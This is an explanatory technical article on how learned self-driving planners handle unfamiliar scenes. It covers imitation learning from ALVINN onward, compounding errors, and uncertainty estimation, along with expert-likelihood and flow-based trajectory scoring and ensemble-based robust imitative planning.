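# How self-driving cars plan under uncertainty and abstain from actions their training data does not support

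## Why a learned driving planner fails outside its training data

A self-driving car is a vehicle that can drive on public roads without a person at the controls for some or all of a trip. Engineers have traditionally split its software into four parts. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a description of the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians around the car. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go. Planning picks the car's trajectory, a timed sequence of future positions that usually covers a few seconds. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

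A planner can be a set of handwritten rules or a neural network trained on recordings of driving. Such a network drives well in scenes that resemble its recordings, but in a scene unlike any of them it can output a dangerous trajectory with high confidence. Many researchers now work on detecting these scenes and getting the car to slow down, stop or hand over control.

In some cars, the network replaces only the planning step and receives a ready-made list of lanes and objects. In "end-to-end" systems, a single trained system turns sensor data into a trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), points out that most end-to-end systems still contain maps, object lists and other intermediate structure, and differ from the older design mainly in that their makers train all of it to improve the final plan. Most now output trajectories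 instead of raw steering commands, partly because software can check a trajectory for collisions or lane departures before the car drives it.

### Imitation learning and ALVINN

Most learned planners are trained by imitation learning, in which the planner learns to reproduce the recorded driving of an expert, either a person or a simulated driver. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats driving as an ordinary prediction problem in which a network takes the sensor readings from one moment and predicts what the expert did next.

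Learned driving is older than modern deep learning. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) described a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, an 8 by 32 laser range image, and a unit recording whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active output unit.

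Pomerleau trained this first network on 1,200 computer-generated road images. Its expert was therefore the road generator, which labelled each image with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network came within two units of the correct answer about 90% of the time on new artificial images. It also drove 400 metres along a real path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

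In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the next version to match a human driver's steering, using about five minutes of that person's driving. The system then drove at up to 20 miles per hour on dirt tracks, a bicycle path and a lined highway, with a separately trained network for each kind of road.

### A roundabout and a planner that has never seen one

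Suppose a company trains a planner in a town where traffic drives on the right and every junction is a right-angled crossing. The car then reaches a roundabout with the instruction to turn left. In every training recording, the car followed that instruction by turning left across the junction. At the roundabout, the same turn takes it head-on into the circulating traffic. If the instruction were to go straight, the straight path it learned would take it over the central island.

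Distribution shift is a difference between the scenes in the training data and the scenes on the road. A scene or action that the training data does not cover is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Some shift is close to unavoidable. According to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), many motion-prediction models are built on the assumption that training and deployment data have the same distribution, which is rarely true on real roads. It gives the example of an animal crossing the road, which recordings seldom contain.

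A learned planner outputs a trajectory even in an unfamiliar scene because a neural network produces an output for every possible input. Training adjusts the output for scenes similar to the recorded ones and leaves it more or less to chance elsewhere. In ALVINN, one of the 45 steering units always had the highest activation, whether the camera faced a road, a wall or a lake, and no unit represented "unfamiliar". Pomerleau added an estimate of the network's reliability only in later work. Modern planners that output probabilities have the same problem, because those probabilities describe which trajectory the expert would favour if the scene is of a kind the network has learned.

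Recent driving models still fail in this way. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven of them in the simulator CARLA on pairs of routes that had the same location and traffic but differed in one respect, such as an obstacle of an unfamiliar type. The models' success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. When trucks or hay bales blocked the road completely, the models should have stopped and waited, but they often kept following the lane. One of them, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed. The success rate of a rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data fell by less than 2%. The researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenes, so this isn't a fair comparison with the learned models, but it shows that the scenes were solvable.

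What a network does in an unfamiliar scene depends on which cues it learned to use in training, and those can be the wrong ones. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a faint dirt road with a clear ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Inspecting its hidden units showed that it had been steering mostly by the ditch. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists newer shortcuts, including copying the expert's previous action and relying on the car's own speed. In tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, a planner called PlanT 2.0 avoided construction sites without fault when traffic cones were present. With the cones removed and only the large warning sign left, its score dropped from 100 to 0, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object.

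### How small errors compound

The roundabout is a shift that the world imposes. A planner can also produce one by itself, on a road it knows.

Suppose the expert almost always drives in the middle of the lane. The network copies this well but not perfectly, and at some point it steers slightly too far right. The car is now 30 centimetres off centre, where the expert seldom drove, so the network has few examples and its next output is probably a little worse. That puts the car 60 centimetres off centre, where the network has no examples. Each error makes the next more likely, and the recordings don't show how to steer back. Pomerleau pointed out in 1988 that a network's training must include recovering from mistakes as well as driving accurately. Two years later, he shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 extra copies in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres off its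 line. He paired each copy with the steering that would correct the error.

The mathematics came later. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

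J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of decisions in the drive, and J is the expected total cost when each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The expert is π* and the learned planner is π. The error rate ε is the probability that the planner chooses a different action from the expert in a scene drawn from the expert's driving.

The chance that the planner makes its first mistake at any given step is at most ε. After that mistake, the car may be in an unfamiliar situation, where the training guarantees nothing, so each of the remaining steps (at most T) may incur the full cost of 1. Each step therefore adds at most εT to the expected cost, and all T steps together add at most εT².

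The table is for a planner that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. It compares the expected number of bad steps if the car recovers from each mistake immediately with the expected number if it never recovers from its first mistake.

| Length of drive | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Upper bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (100 steps) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 20 seconds (200 steps) | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
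| 40 seconds (400 steps) | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the drive doubles the second column and nearly quadruples the third.

This is a worst case, and theorists disagree about how much of it is inherent in imitation. Ross and colleagues showed that growth is no worse than linear if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake and the error rate holds in the states that the learned planner itself reaches. The second condition generally requires collecting the expert's answers while the learned planner drives. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that recordings of a deterministic expert are enough for linear growth if the planner is trained with the logarithmic loss and uses one policy for all time steps.

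Those guarantees may not apply to driving, though. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that they require a very strict match with the expert's actions, which is feasible for discrete choices such as words or chess moves but not for continuous quantities such as a steering angle. They constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator suffers an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. They designed these problems to be hard, so the results don't establish that errors grow this way on ordinary roads, but they do rule out a general guarantee that a better training algorithm will fix the problem.

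Two common practices in robotics help, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025). One is to predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before observing again, which prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable by itself. The other is to add small random disturbances while the expert drives, so that the recordings contain corrections. This resembles Pomerleau's shifted images. Neither practice adds examples of situations missing from the recordings, such as roundabouts.

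### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Compounding error also makes planners hard to test. An open-loop test compares the planned trajectory with a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. If the planner steers 30 centimetres too far right, the test records a small error, and the next recorded scene starts with the car back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, usually in a simulator, and must plan from wherever its earlier errors have put the car.

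Open-loop metrics, such as distance from the recorded trajectory, can rank planners very differently from closed-loop driving scores. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between the two measures. UniAD had the smallest distance from the recorded trajectory but the second-worst driving score. They also cite an earlier result in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores at the time.

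Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better. The benchmark NAVSIM scores a planned trajectory on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress along the route. Its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, though across only eight planners. Within the score, progress was a better predictor (0.83) than avoiding collisions (0.45), probably in part because all eight planners avoided nearly all collisions in this test. SafeDrive, the planner with the best safety scores, came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but the scoring protocol they used for this comparison counts slow driving separately, so their explanation looks unproven.

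Closed-loop evidence deserves more weight when judging a planner in unfamiliar scenes, because open-loop tests don't measure whether the planner can recover from its errors. The weakness of closed-loop tests is the simulator, whose traffic and images only approximate real ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

If a planner's output looks equally definite in every situation, the car needs another way to detect that a situation is outside the planner's training data. The usual candidate is a measure of uncertainty, and the kind of uncertainty it measures matters.

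Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a construction site with a layout that never appeared in training. Recordings of many such sites would reduce the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself. For example, a car waiting at a crossing without indicating may turn or go straight. Even a planner trained on a million crossings cannot predict which the car will do, though it can estimate that the chances are roughly even.

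Only epistemic uncertainty indicates missing training data. A car that stopped whenever aleatoric uncertainty was high, meaning that several futures were plausible, would stop at every busy junction, including those its training covers best. Treating low aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that it is safe to proceed is worse, because a network may assign 99% probability to one trajectory at the roundabout even if it has learned nothing about that scene.

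A single network's output does not show whether several actions are reasonable or the network lacks relevant training data. At a fork in the road, ALVINN sometimes produced two widely different steering directions and swung between them. This could mean that both branches are fine or that the network has never met a fork. A common way to tell is to train several networks separately on the same recordings and compare their outputs. The networks should agree in situations with plenty of data, even if they all rate two directions as equally likely. Nothing in their training makes them agree in situations the recordings don't cover.

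Epistemic uncertainty can also come from a network that is too small for its task, as the same review notes, and more recordings alone would not fix that. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated in large models.

### What the car can do about an unfamiliar scene

If the car detects that the roundabout is unfamiliar, it can look for a trajectory that is safe under every one of its models. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three models that score three trajectories. Two of the models each give their highest score to a different trajectory that ends in catastrophe, but combining all three models' scores picks out the remaining, safe one. The method depends on a safe trajectory being among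 the candidates and on the models not all making the same mistake.

The car can also follow its learned plan more cautiously, by driving slower and leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. This leaves more time for a correction, but it doesn't fix a plan that takes the car the wrong way round the island.

The car can also abandon the learned plan and use a fallback, such as stopping, switching to a simpler planner or asking a human. Filos and colleagues propose asking the expert driver when the models' uncertainty is too high for the car to choose a safe course. This requires that a person be ready to answer and that the car can wait safely until they do.

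## Estimating how likely an expert would be to drive a given trajectory

A self-driving car needs to score candidate trajectories to find a safe one or decide that it has none. One possible score is the expert likelihood, the probability density a model assigns to an expert driving that trajectory in the given scene. Because positions are continuous, the probability of an expert driving through one exact sequence of points is zero, so the model gives probability per metre instead. A density can therefore be greater than 1, and its logarithm can be positive.

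In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018), Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine built a planner around this score. Their expert was the CARLA simulator's autopilot, which they recorded for 25 hours in one virtual town.

### A density built one step at a time

The model's input φ consists of a 200 by 200 grid of laser readings around the car, the car's last few positions and the state of the traffic light. A trajectory s is a list of 40 future positions on the ground, ten per second for four seconds. Each position has two coordinates, so s contains 80 numbers.

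A density over 80 numbers at once is hard to write down, so the model splits it into steps:

q(s | φ) = ∏ₜ q(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁, φ)

Each of the 40 factors is the density of the next position, given the scene and the earlier positions in the trajectory. This split is exact for any probability distribution. The assumptions enter with the form of each factor, which comes from *R2P2* (2018) by Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza, a model for forecasting a vehicle's path:

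sₜ = μₜ + σₜzₜ, where μₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₂ + mₜ

Here zₜ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₂ is the position the car would reach by keeping its speed and direction. The neural network outputs only mₜ and σₜ. The term mₜ corrects the constant-velocity position and acts like an acceleration. The spread, σₜ, is a 2 by 2 matrix because each position has two coordinates.

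To generate a trajectory, the model draws noise and applies this equation 40 times. To score a given trajectory, it works backwards and computes the noise that would have produced each position, zₜ = σₜ⁻¹(sₜ − μₜ). The log-density is then

log q(s | φ) = Σₜ [log N(zₜ; 0, I) − log |det σₜ|]

N is the density of the noise. It falls as a position gets more standard deviations away from the model's prediction. The determinant comes from the change of variables between noise and metres, and it lowers the density when the model spreads its prediction over a wider area.

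Suppose the car was 10 metres along the road at one time step and 11 metres at the next. At constant velocity, it would next be at 12 metres. Suppose also that the network's correction is −0.1 metres, because the expert would be braking, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The probability density is then highest at 11.9 metres, where it is 4.0 per metre. At 12.1 metres, two standard deviations further on, it is 0.54 per metre.

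This calculation takes little compute. No position depends on noise from a later step, so the determinant for the whole trajectory is the product of 40 small ones. Rhinehart and his co-authors chose R2P2 for the planner because many other forecasting models of the time could not compute a trajectory's probability.

Training adjusts the network to raise the density of the trajectories that the expert drove. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza point out that this objective penalises a model heavily for missing something the expert did, but does little to stop it from also generating bad trajectories, such as ones that hit an obstacle. R2P2 therefore had a second training term that discouraged bad trajectories. The paper on the imitative planner describes training it only to raise the density of the expert's trajectories.

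### Adding a goal

By itself, the model generates expert-like driving to nowhere in particular. If the car has a goal G, Bayes' rule gives the density of a plan in light of both the scene and the goal:

p(s | G, φ) = q(s | φ) × p(G | s, φ) / p(G | φ)

The denominator is the same for every plan, so it has no effect on which plan is best. Taking logarithms, the planner looks for

s* = argmax [log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ)]

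The first term is the log expert likelihood and the second is the log goal likelihood, which measures how well the plan achieves the goal. The planner searches by gradient ascent, starting from random noise and adjusting it until the sum stops improving. A conventional controller follows the resulting plan for a short time, and then the planner searches again.

Engineers can define the goal after training, so one expert model works with many kinds of goal. For a point goal, the goal likelihood is 1 if the plan ends at one of the given points and 0 otherwise. For a region, it is 1 if the plan ends anywhere inside and 0 otherwise. A softer version puts a normal distribution around each point, so that a plan can end nearby with a lower score. A cost map gives a cost c to each position and multiplies the likelihood by e⁻ᶜ for every position in the plan. With a map of simulated potholes, which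 were absent from training, the car hit 10 of 230 in the training town, compared with 177 without the map. It also drove in the wrong lane 1.5% of the time, up from zero, and failed to finish one run in ten.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the expert model predicts that the car will be 20 metres ahead at the end of the plan, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The goal is at 24 metres, with a tolerance (the standard deviation of the goal likelihood) of 2 metres. Leaving out constants, the planner maximises

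−(s − 20)²/(2 × 1²) − (s − 24)²/(2 × 2²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives an average of the two positions, each weighted by one over its squared standard deviation: (20 × 1 + 24 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 20.8 metres. The goal has moved the plan less than a metre. With a tighter tolerance it moves the plan much further:

| Goal tolerance | Best plan | Expert density, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
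| 4 m | 20.2 m | 97% |
| 2 m | 20.8 m | 73% |
| 1 m | 22.0 m | 14% |
| 0.5 m | 23.2 m | 0.6% |
| None (exact point) | 24.0 m | 0.03% |

When the goal is an exact point, the planner still returns the most expert-like trajectory to it, even if an expert would almost never go there.

### Goals on the wrong side of the road

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine tested this trade-off by placing every goal in the lane for oncoming traffic. The car was supposed to follow the general direction of the goals while staying in its own lane. It made ten runs in the training town and ten in a second town. In the training town, it reached its destination every time and spent 0.34% of the time in the wrong lane. In the second town, it reached its destination seven times and spent 3.16% of the time in the wrong lane. With correct goals, it had finished every run in both towns, spending 0% of the time in the wrong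 lane in the training town and 0.41% in the second.

The expert likelihood mostly worked as intended, though ten runs per town is a small test and three failures in ten is a lot for a car. A more serious limitation is that the researchers, who knew the goals were wrong, had to increase the goal tolerance to get this result. A car in traffic usually lacks that information, and a tolerance loose enough to protect it from bad goals also makes it follow good ones less closely.

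Other bad goals hurt performance more. When the researchers moved half of the goals at random, typically by several metres, the car finished 70% of runs in the training town and 50% in the second town. In ordinary driving among other vehicles, the planner with soft goals finished 92% of runs in the training town and all runs in the second, while the best earlier imitation method finished 92% and 66%. However, the earlier methods drove from camera images, while this one used laser readings.

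The paper also reports that, in the chosen plans, the log expert likelihood averages about 104 and the log goal likelihood about −4. The authors conclude that the expert model mostly dominates, but these numbers don't show that, because the size of a log-density depends on the unit of length. If the positions are in metres, converting them to centimetres would turn 104 into about −264 without changing which plan is best. Each term's influence on the choice depends on how much it varies between plans.

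### The same distribution in diffusion and flow-matching planners

Many planners from 2025 and 2026 generate trajectories by diffusion or flow matching, two techniques best known from image generators. To build a diffusion planner, engineers add random noise to recorded trajectories and train a network to remove it. The trained planner starts from pure noise and, guided by the scene, removes it step by step until a trajectory remains. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that flow matching produces samples of similar quality in far fewer steps, which is useful because a moving car has little time to plan.

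FlowDrive, a planner by Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), is a typical example of flow matching. Each training example pairs some random noise x₀ with a recorded trajectory x₁ and picks a point on the straight line between them:

xᵤ = (1 − u)x₀ + ux₁, with u between 0 and 1

The network receives xᵤ, u and the scene, and learns to predict the velocity along the line, x₁ − x₀. Many lines pass close to any point, so the network learns their average velocity there. To produce a plan, the network starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from u = 0 to u = 1. Different noise can lead to different trajectories, such as following a slow car or overtaking it.

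If training succeeds, these trajectories are samples from q(s | φ), the same distribution that the imitative model estimates. Unlike the imitative model, a flow planner has no formula for the density. Its velocity field represents the distribution only implicitly (*SAD-Flower*, 2025).

The density can still be recovered by tracking how the flow squeezes or spreads the noise:

log q(x₁ | φ) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ div v(xᵤ, u, φ) du

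To score a trajectory x₁, the calculation runs the flow backwards to find the noise x₀ that leads to it. The log-density of x₁ is the log-density of that noise, log p₀(x₀), minus the divergence of the velocity v added up along the path from x₀ to x₁. The divergence is the rate at which neighbouring points move apart, and the density falls as they do. For example, suppose a one-dimensional flow turns noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre into positions with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Its divergence adds up to log 0.5, or about −0.69. Subtracting this raises the log-density by 0.69, which doubles the density because the same probability fits into half the space.

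*MotionDiffuser* (2023) applies this method to driving. It is a diffusion model that predicts the movements of several road users, and it computes the log-probability of its own predictions so that it can keep the more likely ones. The computation needed for the exact divergence grows with the square of the number of coordinates, so the paper suggests compressing the trajectories first or estimating the divergence from random samples. In robotics, *Joint Flow Trajectory Optimization For Feasible Robot Motion Generation from Video Demonstrations* (2025) scores candidate arm movements by their average log-likelihood under a flow.

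### Why many planners can sample but not cheaply score

An accurate likelihood is difficult to compute because it takes many steps. Ai, He and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* that it usually takes 100 to 1,000 evaluations of the network, and that results with ten or fewer are very inaccurate. Engineers have found ways to generate samples in a few steps, but most of these methods don't compute the likelihood.

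DriveAnchor, a flow-matching planner that Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran in a real vehicle on city streets, makes four network calls in about 2 milliseconds on a computer designed for cars. At that speed, 100 to 1,000 calls would take 50 to 500 milliseconds, not counting the time to compute the divergence. A planner that updates ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for all the computation in each update. The estimate by Ai and colleagues comes from image models, and a trajectory has far fewer numbers than an image, so driving may need fewer calls. They also propose training the network to predict the accumulated divergence directly, which cut the number of evaluations about a hundredfold on small images.

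Many planners choose among their samples in other ways. The most elaborate version of FlowDrive generates 30 candidates and picks one with handwritten rules. DriveAnchor starts from 2,398 recorded trajectories, corrects each to fit the scene, and keeps the 50 that the network would change least if it corrected them again. Yan and colleagues note that the size of this second correction does not measure safety. A separate program rejects candidates that would collide or that the car can't physically drive, and in the version meant for production, a rule-based planner takes over if none are left. The version they demonstrated on the road lacked this fallback. In *Temporally Decoupled Diffusion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues have the network output a confidence score with each trajectory. The score is fast to compute, but it is a separate prediction, not a probability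 density.

Some diffusion planners compute a likelihood during training, but it is not the expert likelihood. *ReCogDrive* (2025) and *FeaXDrive* (2026) improve an imitation-trained planner by reinforcement learning, which requires the probability of each output. Every noise-removal step in ReCogDrive is a normal distribution, so its log-probability is easy to calculate, and the method adds these up to get the log-probability of one particular path from noise to trajectory. Many other paths can end in the same trajectory, so the total is not the log-likelihood of the trajectory itself.

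Even an exact density from one of these planners may not reflect how likely the expert is to drive a trajectory. According to the FlowDrive paper, about 350,000 of every million scenarios in one driving dataset show a stationary car, and only about one shows a lane change with a vehicle ahead. FlowDrive therefore makes rare manoeuvres more frequent in training, which improves the driving but also makes them more likely under the model than they are for a human. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses "guidance", which deliberately exaggerates the effect of nearby vehicles on the plan, so its samples come from a sharpened version of the learned distribution. *GuideFlow* (2025) warns that flow planners often collapse to the most common driving pattern, which leaves too little density on reasonable alternatives.

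### Unlikely actions and unfamiliar scenes

A low expert likelihood can indicate a bad plan. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine tested this on 1,650 scenes held out of training. They rejected any plan whose combined score fell more than one standard deviation below the average for plans to the expert's actual destination. This rule rejected 97.5% of plans to points 2.5 metres off the road and 10.6% of plans to the expert's destination. With equal numbers of both kinds of plan, about 90% of the rejected plans were bad. If only one plan in a hundred were bad, the same error rates would mean that about 8% of the rejected plans were bad. The rule also rejected 26% of plans to ordinary points on the route 20 metres ahead.

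Those bad plans were all unlikely actions in familiar scenes. The roundabout from the previous section is an unfamiliar scene, so the scores there may be meaningless for every action, including the safe ones.

The expert likelihood does not reliably reveal this because it is a conditional density, which must integrate to 1 over all possible trajectories in every scene, familiar or not. If the density is low for some trajectories, it must be higher for others, and at the roundabout those could include the left turn into oncoming traffic. The model could also spread the density thinly over many trajectories, which would lower every score, but nothing in its training makes it do so.

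Another weakness of a fixed threshold on the score is that the expert is more predictable in some scenes than in others, even among scenes the training data covers well. Suppose the spread is 1 centimetre in each direction for a car waiting at a red light and 10 centimetres for a car pulling out to overtake. By the formula above, a typical trajectory at the light then scores 184 higher over 40 steps than a typical overtaking trajectory. A threshold high enough to reject bad plans at the light would also reject good plans for overtaking.

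The obvious remedy is to have a second model estimate the density of the scene itself, p(φ), and have the car abstain when that density is low, but such models can assign unfamiliar inputs a higher density than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with images. A model called Glow, trained on a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles called CIFAR-10, assigned photographs of house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 numbers in each image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2 to the power of 3,300 in density. Two other types of model also assigned the house numbers a higher density. A model trained on house numbers assigned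 CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than new photographs of house numbers.

One explanation is that house numbers are simpler images, with less variation from pixel to pixel. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a related explanation, that familiar inputs need not lie where the density is highest. In the imitative model, for example, the likeliest value of all 80 noise numbers is zero, which gives a perfectly smooth trajectory, but their squares typically add up to about 80. The smooth trajectory therefore has a log-density about 40 higher than a typical sample, yet the model practically never generates anything like it. This is harmless when choosing a plan, since a smooth one is usually fine, but it makes high density an unreliable sign that a trajectory is familiar. The 2019 paper proposes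 flagging inputs whose density is too far above or below the usual value for training data. This caught several of the difficult cases, though not all.

Better training would not remove the problem entirely. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh show that density values depend on how the data is described. Suppose the braking distances in a dataset are spread evenly between 0 and 100 metres, so they all have the same density. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the dataset recorded the same stops by initial speed instead, the fastest would have the highest density and the slowest the lowest. Both sets of densities are exactly right, even though they differ for the same stops.

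### Does the objection apply to driving?

Likelihood can detect unfamiliar inputs in some settings. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested invertible models, the broad family that includes R2P2, on 47 datasets of ordinary tables of numbers. Likelihood had an average AUROC of 86%, the best of the 14 methods they compared. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unusual case as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. They also cite a test on images in which Glow had an AUROC of 6.4% at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to the tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between them.

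This is somewhat reassuring about trajectories, which have about as many numbers as a typical row in those tables, though successive positions are strongly correlated. But an unfamiliar scene is closer to the case in which likelihood failed, because the laser grid alone has 80,000 values and neighbouring cells are related in much the same way as neighbouring pixels.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that the problem comes from computing likelihood on raw pixels, not from likelihood itself. Their diffusion model still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers when it worked on raw images. It performed much better when a separately trained network first summarised the images' content, with an average AUROC of 93.2% on four sets of unfamiliar images. With a different summarising network,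 the average was only 63.8%. A simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training example scored close to the diffusion model with both networks (93.1% and 66.6%), which suggests that performance depended mostly on the summary. A car using this approach would therefore need a summary that keeps the features that make a scene dangerous, such as the direction of traffic around a roundabout.

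The problem remains unsolved. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of corrections, including comparing two models' likelihoods and adjusting for an input's complexity. It criticises all five for reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers.

A single model's expert likelihood is therefore useful for comparing actions in scenes that resemble its training data, but it is weak evidence that a scene does resemble that data. In later simulator experiments, it failed to predict crashes. Much of the work that followed uses the same kind of density model but trains several copies and compares their scores.

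## Scoring trajectories when the models disagree

Robust imitative planning (RIP), which Filos and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains several expert-likelihood models and scores every trajectory under all of them. When the models score a trajectory differently, the planner needs an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one.

### Several models of the same expert

Filos and colleagues write y for a trajectory, x for the scene and qₖ(y | x) for the density under model k. The densities have the same step-by-step form as in the single-model planner. A recurrent network processes the trajectory one position at a time and outputs the mean and spread for each position.

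The K models start from different random weights, and each trains on its own resample of the recordings. A resample is a set of examples drawn at random with replacement, equal in size to the original dataset. On average it contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them several times.

The justification is Bayesian. Many settings θ of a network's weights fit the same recordings D about equally well, and each describes the expert in a way that is consistent with the data. Bayes' rule gives each setting a posterior probability, p(θ | D). Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so RIP treats the K trained models as samples from it, which is a rough approximation when K is small. Filos and colleagues also tried dropout, which gets many models out of one network by randomly switching off some of its units each time.

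### The objective and the search

RIP looks for the trajectory

y* = argmax [⊕ₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)]

The symbol ⊕ stands for the aggregation rule, and the second term is the log goal likelihood from the single-model planner. The goal term is the same under every model, so it stays outside the rule. Filos and colleagues compare four rules:

- Single model: log q₁(y | x), which is the planner of Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine.
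- Best case: maxₖ log qₖ(y | x).
- Mean of logs: (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ(y | x).
- Worst case: minₖ log qₖ(y | x).

They propose the last two and use the others for comparison. The worst-case rule comes from robust control, a branch of engineering in which engineers design for the worst conditions consistent with what is known.

As before, the planner searches by gradient ascent. With the worst-case rule, each step improves the trajectory's score under the model that currently gives it the lowest score. That model can change from step to step, so the search moves towards trajectories that score reasonably well under all the models.

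Filos and colleagues also tried a faster search that considers only 64 typical trajectories, obtained by clustering the expert's recorded plans. It was 20 times as fast and worked as well in familiar scenes, but it failed in unfamiliar ones, probably because plans recorded at right-angled junctions may include no path round a roundabout.

### Four trajectories at a roundabout

The example below again uses the car that meets its first roundabout. Trajectory y₁ turns left into oncoming traffic, y₂ crosses the central island, y₃ slows and joins the roundabout to the right, and y₄ joins it to the right without slowing for the traffic already there. The numbers are invented log-likelihoods under three models, and all four trajectories serve the goal equally well.

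| Trajectory | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Best case | Mean of logs | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −1 | −9 | −8 | −1 | −6 | −9 | 12.7 |
| y₂ | −8 | −1 | −9 | −1 | −6 | −9 | 12.7 |
| y₃ | −3 | −3.5 | −4 | −3 | −3.5 | −4 | 0.17 |
| y₄ | −1.5 | −1.5 | −7 | −1.5 | −3.33 | −7 | 6.7 |

A planner with only model 1 picks y₁, and one with only model 2 picks y₂. The best-case rule is no better, because y₁ and y₂ tie for first place. The mean of logs ranks y₄ slightly above y₃. Only the worst-case rule picks y₃, which doesn't score highly under any model but scores at least −4 under all of them.

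The last column is RIP's measure of disagreement:

u(y) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y | x)]

If the car abstains whenever u exceeds 5, it rejects y₄ and accepts y₃. It would therefore abstain at this roundabout if it used the mean of logs, but drive on if it used the worst-case rule. The next section covers how engineers set such a threshold.

The planner needs both the score and the variance, because low variance only means that the models agree. A trajectory that scored −20 under all three models would have zero variance, even though each score indicates that an expert would almost never drive it.

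RIP also checks the variance only for the trajectory it has chosen. The high values for y₁ and y₂ indicate something about this scene is unusual, yet a car using the worst-case rule would drive y₃ without warning. That is reasonable if the aim is to find a safe action, but a low u(y*) is not evidence that the scene is familiar.

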